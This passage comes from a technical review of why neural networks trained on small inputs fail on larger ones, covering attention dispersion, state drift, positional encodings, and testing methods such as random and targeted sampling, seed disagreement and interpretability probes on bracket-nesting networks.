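In the main steering experiment, which used numbers from 1 to 128, 26 of 100 seeds produced two-stage networks when both layers started with weights of the same typical size (a standard deviation of 0.01). Someone who trained five networks this way would have a 22% chance of getting none that generalize, and could not detect the failure from scores at the training length.

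Very small changes to the starting scales removed the variation. All 100 networks became two-stage when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012 instead. A plausible explanation from Gatmiry and colleagues is that the layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything useful, the loss is already close to zero, so almost no gradient remains to make the second layer contribute. Raising the second layer's scale too far hurt performance slightly, because some of the resulting networks relied too heavily on that layer and did worse on long lists.

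Task difficulty also matters. Nearly all seeds gave single-stage networks when the numbers ran only to 64, and most gave two-stage networks when they ran to 512. Widening the network had the opposite effect to making the task harder. At 256 numbers, every network with 32 values per position was two-stage, and no network with 80 was. In this case, extra capacity made the single-stage solution, which generalizes poorly, more likely.

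### The simpler solution sometimes wins

Many researchers expect neural networks to favour simple solutions, and expect these to generalize better. The baseline sorting experiment partly supports the first expectation, since about three quarters of the networks left the second layer unused. But those were the networks that failed, which contradicts the second expectation.

Gatmiry and colleagues then trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list. The lists again had 16 numbers, but these were drawn from 1 to 4,096 and could repeat. Both types of solution appeared, and this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

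Two-stage networks do badly when many numbers lie close to the minimum, and single-stage networks do worse when the list contains many duplicates. On average, only about 0.2 other numbers lie within 50 of the minimum in a list of 16, compared with about 12 in a list of 1,024. Duplicates build up much more slowly. In the list of 1,024, any given value appears only 0.25 times on average. Growing the list therefore exposes the two-stage networks' weakness long before the single-stage networks' weakness.

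A third task was making change greedily. The network receives a set of coin values and a sum, and must repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fits and write down what remains. Training used sets of eight coins. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to generalize better, but the link was weaker, and the networks formed a continuous range instead of two clusters.

Simplicity, measured by the number of attention layers, does not predict which network will generalize, though a different measure might rank the solutions differently. A better predictor is whether the inputs that a solution handles badly become more common as input size grows. For sorting and minimum-finding, we can work this out with elementary probability if we already know which inputs those are.

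### Attention spread over too many items

Some of the trouble comes from the arithmetic of attention and would arise even if the data did not change in character. An attention head gives every item a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose that the right item's score is higher than those of n competitors by a margin m. The right item then receives the weight

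1/(1 + n·e^(−m)),

which is more than half only if m is greater than log n (the natural logarithm). A margin of 5 copes with about 148 competitors, since e^5 ≈ 148. With the same margin, the right item gets 91% of the weight against 15 competitors, 13% against 1,023, and less than 1% against 16,383.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that this dispersion is unavoidable in a transformer that reads tokens from a finite vocabulary. Once the network's weights are fixed, the gap between its highest and lowest attention scores cannot exceed some bound δ. No item can then receive an attention weight above e^δ/n, which shrinks towards zero as the number of items n grows.

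The input length at which this matters depends on the spread. When Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of computer code, the average spread across its attention heads was 5.69. A head with that spread could give at most about 7% of its weight to any one token. But many heads don't need to single out one token, and the widest spread in the larger Gemma 7B was 32.74, which is enough to do so in any input a computer could hold. The theorem guarantees eventual failure, but estimating the input length at which it occurs requires measurements like these.

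To see dispersion in a trained network, the same researchers trained a network with a single attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, where guessing would score 10%. Sharpening the attention when it became too spread out raised accuracy at 1,024 items only slightly, to 57.7%.

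That small gain suggests that dispersion was only part of the problem. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained the same kind of network and then replaced the softmax with a rule that takes the item with the highest score, which rules out dispersion. Accuracy at 4,096 items was still only 36.3%. Like the single-stage sorters, the network had learned a comparison that was too coarse for large inputs. Its scores included a small fixed bonus or penalty for each class, and these differed by 0.002 to 0.006 of the priority range. Among 16 items, the top two priorities are about 0.06 apart on average, so the bias seldom matters. Among 4,096 they are about 0.0002 apart, and the network often picks an item because of its class.

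A second network in the same paper had the opposite fault. It compared priorities directly and counted how many rivals outranked each item, but it was trained with a soft version of the count. Its score fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand made the counts exact without changing the weights, it scored at least 99.96% at every size and on every seed. The network had learned the right procedure, and the soft count had caused its errors. Re-running the same weights with sharper attention is therefore a useful way to tell whether a failure comes from dispersion or from a faulty comparison.

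Dispersion also does not always cause errors, since later parts of a network can recover the answer from a blend, as in the single-stage sorters at the training length. Log n is the correct threshold only when all the competitors are the same distance below the best score. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the necessary sharpness depends on how many competitors lie at each distance, and that it can grow as slowly as the square root of log n or as fast as the square of log n.

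Dispersion matters in much larger systems too. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies it as the cause when language models fail to find the right document among a million tokens of text. In other cases the scores are again the cause. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs, HiLS and Native Sparse Attention, that limit how much text each attention step can read. Both kept their attention about equally concentrated as the text grew. After training on 8,000 tokens, HiLS found a planted fact in 128,000 tokens every time. Native Sparse Attention found it only 9% of the time, because it no longer ranked the right block of text first.

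### Losing track of a state

Errors can also build up over a long computation. Li and colleagues trained language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects, and the models learned one of two methods. The pairing models used only the pairing method, while the parity-first models first worked out whether the combined shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce.

The researchers told the two types apart mainly by activation patching. They changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changed the answer, then ran the altered sequence again while restoring the original internal values at the first few positions of one layer. If the original answer returned, those positions still held information the network needed. In both types, the stretch of early positions that no longer mattered grew exponentially from layer to layer, as pairing predicts. But in the parity-first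 models, restoring the values in a region of the middle layers brought back part of the answer without its parity, so the network must have computed the parity earlier.

Two other tests supported this result. A simple classifier trained on the internal values could predict the parity from the early layers of parity-first models, but only from the last layer of pairing models, if at all. The parity-first models also contained attention heads that attended almost exclusively to odd shuffles. The strongest such head for three objects favoured odd shuffles at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the nearest equivalent in a pairing model.

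Pairing and parity-first models were both perfect up to a cutoff close to the training length of 100, and then accuracy dropped steeply. Li and colleagues define the cutoff as the length at which accuracy falls below 98%. Pairing models had the same cutoff for the parity and the full order, while parity-first models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the full order wrong. Pairing models generally had the later cutoff for the full order. This difference was clearest in a small experiment with two pairing models and three parity-first models, all GPT-2 models trained only on sequences of up to 25 shuffles. Only the pairing models could handle 50 shuffles.

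Seven rounds of pairing cover 128 shuffles, and the main model in the study has twelve layers, so depth does not explain a cutoff near 100, at least for ideal pairing. In the graph networks, by contrast, the limit of 3^L steps did come from depth. The networks here may learn partly separate routines for different lengths. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that models generalize further when what they learn at one training length carries over to the others.

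The order of the training data alone could change which method a model learned. The type of model mattered more than its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, while Pythia models tended to learn pairing if they had already trained on ordinary text and parity-first otherwise.

A looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, can avoid the limit on depth by running one loop for each shuffle, but small errors then accumulate. If each loop has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the network gets 97% of 32-step problems right but only 60% of 512-step problems. In practice the error rate may also rise with each loop. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found that repeated updates gradually degrade the internal state, and that the looped networks it studied do not reliably repair it. Mohsenvand measured the same decay in a network performing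 depth-first search on graphs. At the depths covered in training, the correct answer scored about 15 higher than the next-best answer. Deeper in the search, that margin shrank to between 4.4 and −0.6, where a negative margin means the network's answer is wrong.

One form of this drift is a change in the size of the state. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rescaled the state after every loop to match its size after the first loop, and trained each loop to predict the result of one more shuffle. A language model with half a billion parameters, trained on at most 32 shuffles of five objects, then got the full order right 95.5% of the time after 512 shuffles. In a companion experiment, where training used up to 16 shuffles, the model stayed accurate to 16 times the training length with rescaling but to less than 2.2 times without it.

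Even with this remedy, results varied widely between seeds. A version with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 71.7% over three seeds at 16 times the training length, although the best seed scored 100%. Some architectures are much steadier. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) compared step-by-step models with different update rules. Models whose updates depend on their current state reached 1,000 symbols on every seed. Some models with a simpler rule, which multiplies the state and adds to it, did not get beyond the training length, and most of those that did varied from seed to seed.

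### Positions the network has never seen

A network can also fail on a long input because it has no usable encoding for the new positions. The simplest positional encoding gives each position its own trainable list of numbers. If no training example is longer than 16 tokens, the numbers for position 17 never affect the loss, so training never adjusts them to the task.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, isolated this effect with a one-layer network that had to copy the token a fixed number of places before the end. Training sequences were 8 to 16 tokens long. With trainable position labels, the network was perfectly accurate at those lengths but only about 7% accurate on longer sequences, where guessing would score 5%. With the rotary encoding common in today's language models, which makes attention scores depend on the distance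 between two tokens, accuracy declined slowly to 83% at 48 tokens. The rotary network's attention still peaked at the right distance for every seed and length, but dispersion lowered the peak as more tokens shared the weight, and this reduced accuracy.

Rotary encoding rotates a token's internal values through angles proportional to the token's position, at several speeds. The slowest rotations do not complete a full turn within the training length, so longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training. Hu and colleagues trained a 345-million-parameter model with ordinary full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens. The model found a planted fact 100% of the time at that length and 0% of the time at 16,000. The researchers then applied YaRN, a method that shrinks the angles back towards the range used in training, and accuracy at 16,000 tokens rose to 99% without any change to the weights.

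This recovery distinguishes a failure of position from a wrong procedure. The model could still look up a fact, but the unfamiliar angles had stopped it from doing so. Relabelling positions would not help a network that drops carries after three columns, or the single-stage sorters, which have no positional encoding and already fail on short lists. However, YaRN also sharpens attention, so some of the recovery may come from reduced dispersion. YaRN also helped much less on a harder task, following a chain of variable assignments, where accuracy with it was 42% at 8,000 tokens and 21% at 16,000.

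A network can fail on larger inputs because the position labels are unfamiliar or because its procedure is wrong, and the two are sometimes hard to separate. Singh and colleagues' copying network had both problems. They tried stretching and reusing the trained position labels, but accuracy stayed at chance. The network had learned to attend to particular positions within the training range and had never learned a rule about distance, so changing the labels could not fix it.

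A common remedy is to train the network on the position labels that longer inputs use. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) gave short training sequences random position labels, arranged in increasing order, from a range wider than any test would need. Networks trained this way on sequences of at most 40 tokens reached strong accuracy on one task at lengths up to 500.

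Another option is to leave the encoding out, since a transformer that reads from left to right can infer some positional information without it. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) compared this with several common encodings and found that leaving the encoding out worked best. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) found that trainable labels do better when training covers every position, and that networks without them struggle on some tasks, including the copying that induction heads do. It attributed the conflict to the earlier comparison's training set-up, which had left the higher positions untrained.

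Even a network without a positional encoding can come to depend on the positions it saw in training. Hu and colleagues found that, in a HiLS model without one, average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.7% at the training length between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, but fell from 42.0% to 1.0% at 128,000 tokens. Over the same period, a token's exact position became easier to read from the model's internal values. This correlation is consistent with the model learning to rely on absolute position. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in transformers more generally, with performance on long texts peaking partway through training and then worsening. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the decline.

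## What can testing from the outside reveal before deployment?

All the failures described so far produce wrong answers, so a tester who knows nothing about a network's internals can still catch them by running the right inputs, but choosing those inputs is difficult.

### Zero errors in a thousand tests

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs from some source. The chance that it passes all m tests drawn independently at random from that source is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no errors in m tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/m. This bound is 0.3% for 1,000 tests and 0.03% for 10,000.

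The bound applies only to inputs from the source that supplied the tests. Passing every test on random ten-digit sums gives no bound for 100-digit sums, or for ten-digit sums from a source that produces long carries more often.

The imaginary carry-dropping network from the first section fails on about 3 in 10,000 ten-digit sums. A test of 1,000 random ten-digit sums will usually miss the defect, and the tester needs about 10,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The defect is easier to find on larger inputs. The same 95% chance requires about 700 random sums at 100 digits and about 70 at 1,000 digits.

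Aimed sampling needs far fewer tests. The tester can build one ten-digit sum for each length of carry chain, from one column summing to 9 up to nine such columns. These nine tests expose the defect and show that the network's limit is three columns.

Few guesses are that exact. Suppose instead that the tester suspects a class that makes up 1 in 1,000 random inputs, and the network fails on 30% of this class and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is again 3 in 10,000, but nine tests from the class give a 96% chance of finding an error. A tester with ten suspect classes could cover them all with 90 tests. If the defect lies outside all ten, those 90 tests will miss it, but 10,000 random tests would probably still find it, so it makes sense to run both.

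### Longer routes on unfamiliar maps

The most direct way to check how a network handles larger inputs is to test it at several sizes between the training size and the size expected in deployment. For many tasks, though, "size" can mean more than one thing. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) separates map size from the distance between start and goal by placing small maps, up to 6 × 6 cells, at random positions inside 10 × 10 maps. The placement doesn't change a small map's correct path, and the full map is always 10 × 10, so the distance can vary while the map size stays fixed.

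*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates new maps from longer routes. Its maps are grids with some links blocked. An eight-layer transformer had to give the shortest route between two nodes as a string of compass directions, without writing out intermediate steps. It first trained on ten million random walks across all the maps, including the test maps, which taught it which nodes are neighbours. After that, it always produced valid paths but never the shortest ones. It then trained on shortest routes of at most 20 steps on a single map of 2,000 nodes.

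On three other maps that shared no nodes with the training map, the network found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route had 20 steps or fewer. Accuracy fell sharply on longer routes, and the decline was nearly the same on the training map as on the new ones.

The extra chances for error on longer routes explain only a small part of the decline. Tong and colleagues split each long route into two pieces of at most 20 steps and asked the network for each piece separately.

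| Steps in the route | Whole route right | Both pieces right | Whole route right, given that both pieces are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 77% | 85% | 81% |
| 31–40 | 53% | 80% | 59% |

At 31 to 40 steps, the network failed on 41% of the routes whose two pieces it could solve, so testing the parts of a large problem does not reliably show whether the network can solve the whole problem.

Training data largely determined how well the network handled new maps. Under a small fixed budget, the network reached 94% accuracy when trained on one route for each of many pairs of nodes, and 82% when trained on 32 routes for each of fewer pairs. Coverage, the share of the map's nodes that appear in the training questions, limited how accurate the network could become. Pairing each node with more destinations raised accuracy from 8% to only 29% at 4% coverage, but from 47% to 91% at 32% coverage.

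None of this fixed the failure on long routes, but adding a few longer examples to the training data helped. Accuracy at 30 steps rose to nearly 90% when about 1% of the data consisted of slightly longer routes, such as 32 or 34 steps. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made accuracy worse. Adding longer examples increases the route length at which the model starts to fail, so the tester then has to try routes longer than the new examples.

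Reinforcement learning that rewarded only shortest routes kept performance stable for up to 20 passes through the data, whereas ordinary training soon overfitted. But reinforcement learning never beat the best network from ordinary training. The researchers also sampled ten routes per question at test time and kept either the most common or the shortest. This raised accuracy, but it still fell steeply with length.

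Accuracy on inputs larger than those in training can fall below chance. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found this in several models that had to plan through graphs deeper than those in training. In one type of error, a model chose the correct branch but named a node too far along it. A score below chance suggests that the model is following a consistent wrong rule rather than guessing at random.

### Mazes of the same size but a different shape

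Inputs can differ from the training data in ways other than size. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested two published maze-solving networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. Both networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so they can run for longer on larger mazes. Their training mazes were all 9 × 9, had no loops, and started in a dead end.

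With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size tried, up to 99 × 99. By the 3/m rule, this puts an upper bound of about 3% on its error rate at each size. PI-Net solved nearly all the smaller mazes, but its accuracy fell beyond 59 × 59.

The researchers then allowed the starting cell to have more than one neighbour. On 9 × 9 mazes, accuracy dropped from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. The failure rate changed little as the mazes grew, so testing larger mazes of the original kind would not have exposed the problem.

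Loops also caused a rapid drop in accuracy, and the wrong answers helped identify DT-Net's procedure. Dead-end filling, a simple method, blocks off dead ends until only the route remains. It works on mazes without loops but leaves any loops in its answer. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net's output matched dead-end filling's 98.8% of the time, mistakes included. The match is incomplete because dead-end filling also works for starting cells with several neighbours.

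Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on data that included some mazes with loops. Even a very small share of loops greatly raised overall accuracy, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. A tester who repeated only the loop tests after retraining would have missed the new weakness.

### The Neural GPU and its leading zeros

Researchers encountered this problem with the Neural GPU, introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). For an input of length n, it applies the same convolutional layers n times, and each layer updates every cell from its neighbours. The total work grows like n², which is enough for long multiplication. It was the first neural network to learn an algorithm whose running time grows faster than the length of its input.

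In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) got larger Neural GPUs to multiply decimal numbers by training them in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. The trained networks could multiply random numbers much longer than those in training. One had an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers, counting any wrong digit as a failure.

The networks failed much more often on highly regular numbers. A network that correctly gave 2 × 2 = 4 could produce a long string of wrong digits when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits written this way. Errors were also much more common on problems with long carries, which the researchers built by choosing factors whose product was 10^100 or 10^100 − 1.

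Long carries also caused errors in addition that random tests almost never revealed. Most of the decimal networks became unreliable once a carry had to travel more than about six places. Adding hard examples to the training data helped, and the resulting networks usually handled carries of 20 places but not 30. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry in training could travel further than 20 places.

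To see how much depended on chance, Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 seeds and recorded the carry length at which each one's error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the seeds, this was between 7 and 9 digits. For another 5.5% it was at least 33, and the best seed reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, they estimated that finding a seed that could handle 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts. (The percentages they report suggest a few million, which is hardly more practical.)

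Later networks have overcome some of these limits. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) reports that a 2018 version of the Neural GPU learned decimal multiplication end to end. The step-by-step controllers described earlier added numbers with thousands of digits.

Long carries are not every network's weak point. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, carries made little difference, and more than 90% of the errors at 100 digits were single-digit mistakes, excluding two runs with almost no correct answers. Other networks, trained on ten-digit sums without labels to match up the digits, often added digits from neighbouring columns when given 11-digit sums. A test suite built around the Neural GPU's trouble with long carries could easily have missed this error.

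### Searching for a failing input

Price and colleagues used their knowledge of arithmetic to choose difficult inputs, but a program can also search for them. It starts with an ordinary input, makes small changes, keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the right answer, and repeats until the network makes a mistake. If the right answer is easy to compute, every failure found this way is certain to be a real mistake.

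This kind of search needs a gradual path from success to failure. It might work well on the single-stage sorters, whose attention becomes less precise as the numbers get closer together, with consecutive integers as the extreme case. If the carry-dropping network were equally confident about every sum, the search would do no better than random sampling, because the network's confidence would not drop on longer carry chains, where it is more likely to be wrong. A search that finds no errors is therefore weaker evidence than a random test that finds none, because no rule like 3/m turns the search result into a bound on the error rate.

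### Two seeds and no answer key

In the zero-padding tests, Price and colleagues noticed that networks trained from different seeds failed on different examples. This suggests that disagreement between networks can serve as a warning sign even when the tester doesn't know the correct answers. If a question has only one right answer and two networks disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong.

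In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) measured how well disagreement between image classifiers predicts their error rate. They trained pairs of networks on the same images with different seeds, then counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. If each network has error rate ε, the disagreement rate can be anywhere from zero, when the errors are identical, to 2ε, when they never overlap. The measured rate was close to ε, so a tester could estimate the error rate without labels for the new images.

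Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, on average over seeds, if the networks trained from different seeds are well calibrated as a group. Roughly, this means that an answer given by 70% of the networks is right 70% of the time. The rates were also approximately equal under many changes in image style, with exceptions such as training on photographs and testing on sketches.

Larger inputs differ from the training data, so estimates of accuracy based on disagreement between models may be unreliable on them. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) reports that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when a tester most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data requires labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, including one based on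 agreement, across 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural changes in the data.

For algorithmic tasks, comparing networks trained with different seeds can be useful even if it doesn't give an exact error rate. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, ten networks with different starting weights were all perfect within the training range of 40 digits but varied widely beyond it. The paper's headline result of more than 98% accuracy at 100 digits comes from the best of ten runs, so another run may do much worse.

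Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained addition networks from hundreds of seeds on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them at 40. At many network sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one successful and one not. If a fraction s of seeds succeed, a sample of k seeds contains both kinds with probability

1 − s^k − (1 − s)^k.

Five seeds have a 94% chance of including both a success and a failure if half of all seeds succeed, but only about a 25% chance if 5.5% succeed, as with the Neural GPU on long carries.

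Failing networks may also disagree with one another, which makes detection more likely because disagreement proves that there is an error. Agreement is only weak evidence that the networks are correct, since networks that share a shortcut can be wrong in the same way. For example, two networks that drop carries beyond the same limit would give identical answers to every sum. In the Neural GPU experiments, networks trained from different seeds failed on different zero-padded numbers, but all of them failed on long enough carries. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer networks did not generalize at any width they tried, despite perfect accuracy within the training range.

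The same signal can help detect failures once a network is in use. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) replaces separately trained networks with predictions sampled from a model of the network's uncertainty. It measures how often these predictions differ from the network's own answers on familiar data, and flags new data if they differ unusually often by comparison.

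### Checking an answer without knowing the right one

When finding the right answer would take too much computation, a tester can still check the network's answers for properties that right answers must have. For example, if a network predicts that A is connected to B and B to C, it must also predict that A is connected to C.

Addition is easy to compute directly, but it shows why the choice of property to check matters. A whole number leaves the same remainder on division by 9 as the sum of its digits. In 241,736 + 358,265, the two numbers leave remainders of 5 and 2, so the answer must leave 7. The correct answer, 600,001, leaves 7, but the carry-dropping network's answer, 500,001, leaves 6. Dropping one carry lowers the answer by a power of ten, and no power of ten is divisible by 9, so the remainder always changes and this check catches any single dropped carry. Swapping the two numbers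 and checking that the answer stays the same would catch none, because the column sums don't change.

Comparing the lengths of the input and output can sometimes reveal a failure without a reference answer. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy a string of a's and b's, swap the two letters, or reverse the string. Errors rose as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. In copying and swapping, the networks usually got the beginning right but stopped too early, which this check would catch. In reversal, the beginning of the output was wrong too.

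Checking only that a route is valid would miss many errors. In Tong and colleagues' breakdown of failures on routes of 40 to 50 steps, 49% of the wrong answers never reached the destination, 6% used a blocked link, and 45% were valid but longer than necessary. The check would miss that last 45%, and on routes of 10 to 20 steps it would miss 80% of the errors.

A stronger check uses the fact that every section of a shortest route is also a shortest route. The tester can pick two points on the network's route and ask the network for a route between them. If the new route is valid and shorter than the matching section of the original, the original was wrong. If it is not shorter, the original may still be wrong, because the network may have repeated its mistake.

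### Beyond the last size tested

When accuracy declines gradually, as on Tong and colleagues' routes, tests at intermediate sizes give some warning. Other networks fail abruptly. Ye and colleagues' two-layer graph networks had a limit of 9 steps, and a test that stopped there would have shown no problem.

Cai and colleagues trained networks on sums of up to 16 digits and on simpler versions of the task with numbers of up to 32 digits. With some random seeds, the networks could then do full addition at 17 to 32 digits, although accuracy fluctuated during training. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, a range that neither the main task nor the simpler ones had covered. A tester who stopped at 32 digits could have wrongly concluded that a successful network had learned to add numbers of any length.

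Testing much larger random inputs doesn't necessarily solve this. A network trained on ten-digit sums might learn to pass a carry through at most nine columns, the most its training data could require. It would fail on only about one in 22 million random 1,000-digit sums, so it would pass any ordinary random test at that length. An 11-digit sum with a carry through ten columns would expose the flaw, but a tester would have to suspect that carries were the problem to find it.

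Success at ten times the training size is also weak evidence of success at a hundred times, even when the network's weakness grows smoothly. Suppose an attention head scores the right item 7 points above every competitor. By the softmax formula given earlier, that item receives 99% of the weight among 16 items, 87% among 160 and 41% among 1,600. If the network answers correctly whenever the right item has more than half the weight, it will score perfectly at 16 and 160 items and fail at 1,600. The fall from 99% to 87% is an early warning that cannot be seen in the network's answers.

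## Can a network's internals at training size predict its behaviour on larger inputs?

If a network's attention and other internal values on training-size inputs showed which rule it had learned, a tester could predict its failures without first finding the inputs that cause them. The most careful test of this idea uses strings of brackets.

### Two rules that agree in training

A string of brackets is properly nested if, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. A simpler rule compares only the totals. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the simpler rule accepts ")(", where the closing bracket comes first.

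Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of at most 40 brackets. A model could learn to check whether the brackets were properly nested, or only whether there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training strings were filtered so that each satisfied both rules or neither, which meant the right answers did not favour either rule. An ordinary random test would quickly expose a model that only counted, because just one in 11 random orderings of ten opening and ten closing brackets is properly nested.

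The networks had one to three layers and differed in number of heads, random seed, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings similar to those they were trained on. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects all of these strings, while one that compares totals accepts them all.

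These strings also had at most 40 brackets. The experiment tested a new kind of string rather than longer strings, so its results apply to larger inputs only by analogy.

Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted all the unfamiliar strings, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 unexpectedly judged these strings by their first bracket, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejecting it otherwise. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for about half of those that a network should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the rule early in training, then learned to override it on familiar strings but not on others. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts of a network. Many one-layer networks that ended up comparing totals had also scored the same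 as these 18 on the unfamiliar strings earlier in training.

Only 53% of the networks settled at a score below 20% or above 80% on the unfamiliar strings, so rule-following was less all-or-nothing than the paper describes. In three-layer networks, changing only the starting weights or data order sometimes moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

### Heads that track violations

These networks produce their output at an end-of-string marker, so Li and colleagues measured each head's attention from that marker to each bracket. They call a bracket a violation if, counting up to and including it, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. In "())(((", only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if its attention to every violation is higher than its attention to any other bracket, or if its attention to every violation is lower. It counts as a *hierarchical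 head* if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets.

Tracking nesting violations doesn't help a network that compares totals. Even a network that follows the nesting rule doesn't need to track them in training, because every training string with a violation also has unequal totals. If a head tracks them anyway, that is a clue that the network is computing something about nesting.

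No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, and no network had a hierarchical head in its first layer. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected most of them had such a head, so lacking one is much weaker evidence of how a network will behave than having one.

To test prediction on unseen networks, the researchers repeatedly split the 270 networks into 150 for fitting and 120 for testing. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. In a harder test, they held out all the networks that shared one combination of depth and weight decay.

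| Predictor | Settings seen before | Settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the training settings were familiar, they predicted a network's behaviour on larger inputs better than its internals did, partly because depth alone identifies the one-layer networks. The internals were more useful only when the settings were new. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, use no knowledge of brackets, but they did slightly better than the head that the researchers had defined by hand.

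A second experiment tested prediction without help from differences in settings, using 79 six-layer language models that differed essentially only in their seeds. All had learned to turn English statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules turn "The cat will chase the dogs that can swim" into "Will the cat chase the dogs that can swim?", but they give different results for "The cat that can't swim will jump". The useful clue was whether a model had an attention head in its first three layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

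This head predicted whether a model followed the main-clause rule with an AUROC of 0.76, but the practical gain was small. The reported figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule, so always guessing that rule would be correct for about 67% of them. Using the head to predict raises this to about 72%.

### What a tester would need

The method requires comparing many trained networks. This was practical for the bracket networks, which had at most about 153,000 parameters each and took around 25 hours in total to train on one modern graphics processor. Training hundreds of copies of a large language model for the same purpose would be impractical. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger models.

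The tester also has to know the candidate rules. Someone who had never thought of the nesting rule would not have looked for violations of it, and even the researchers' own pair of rules left out the one about the first bracket. Finally, the tester needs evidence linking a head to a rule. The researchers established this link by running networks on labelled inputs that distinguish the rules, but a tester who has those inputs can run the new network on them directly. For brackets, testing the network on a handful of such strings would show which rule it had learned more reliably than examining any attention head.

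Examining a network's internals is more useful if the tester can calibrate on cases that take little compute to test, then apply the result where direct testing would take too much. For example, a tester might learn which internal signals correlate with success in networks trained on 16 items and tested on 64, then look for those signals in a network trained on 1,000. The correlation would have to hold at the larger scale, though, and in the bracket experiment it weakened noticeably when only depth and weight decay changed.

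### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule by flattening attention, so that every head gave equal weight to all earlier positions. They distinguished two kinds of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations, while sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket of the string is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other brackets.

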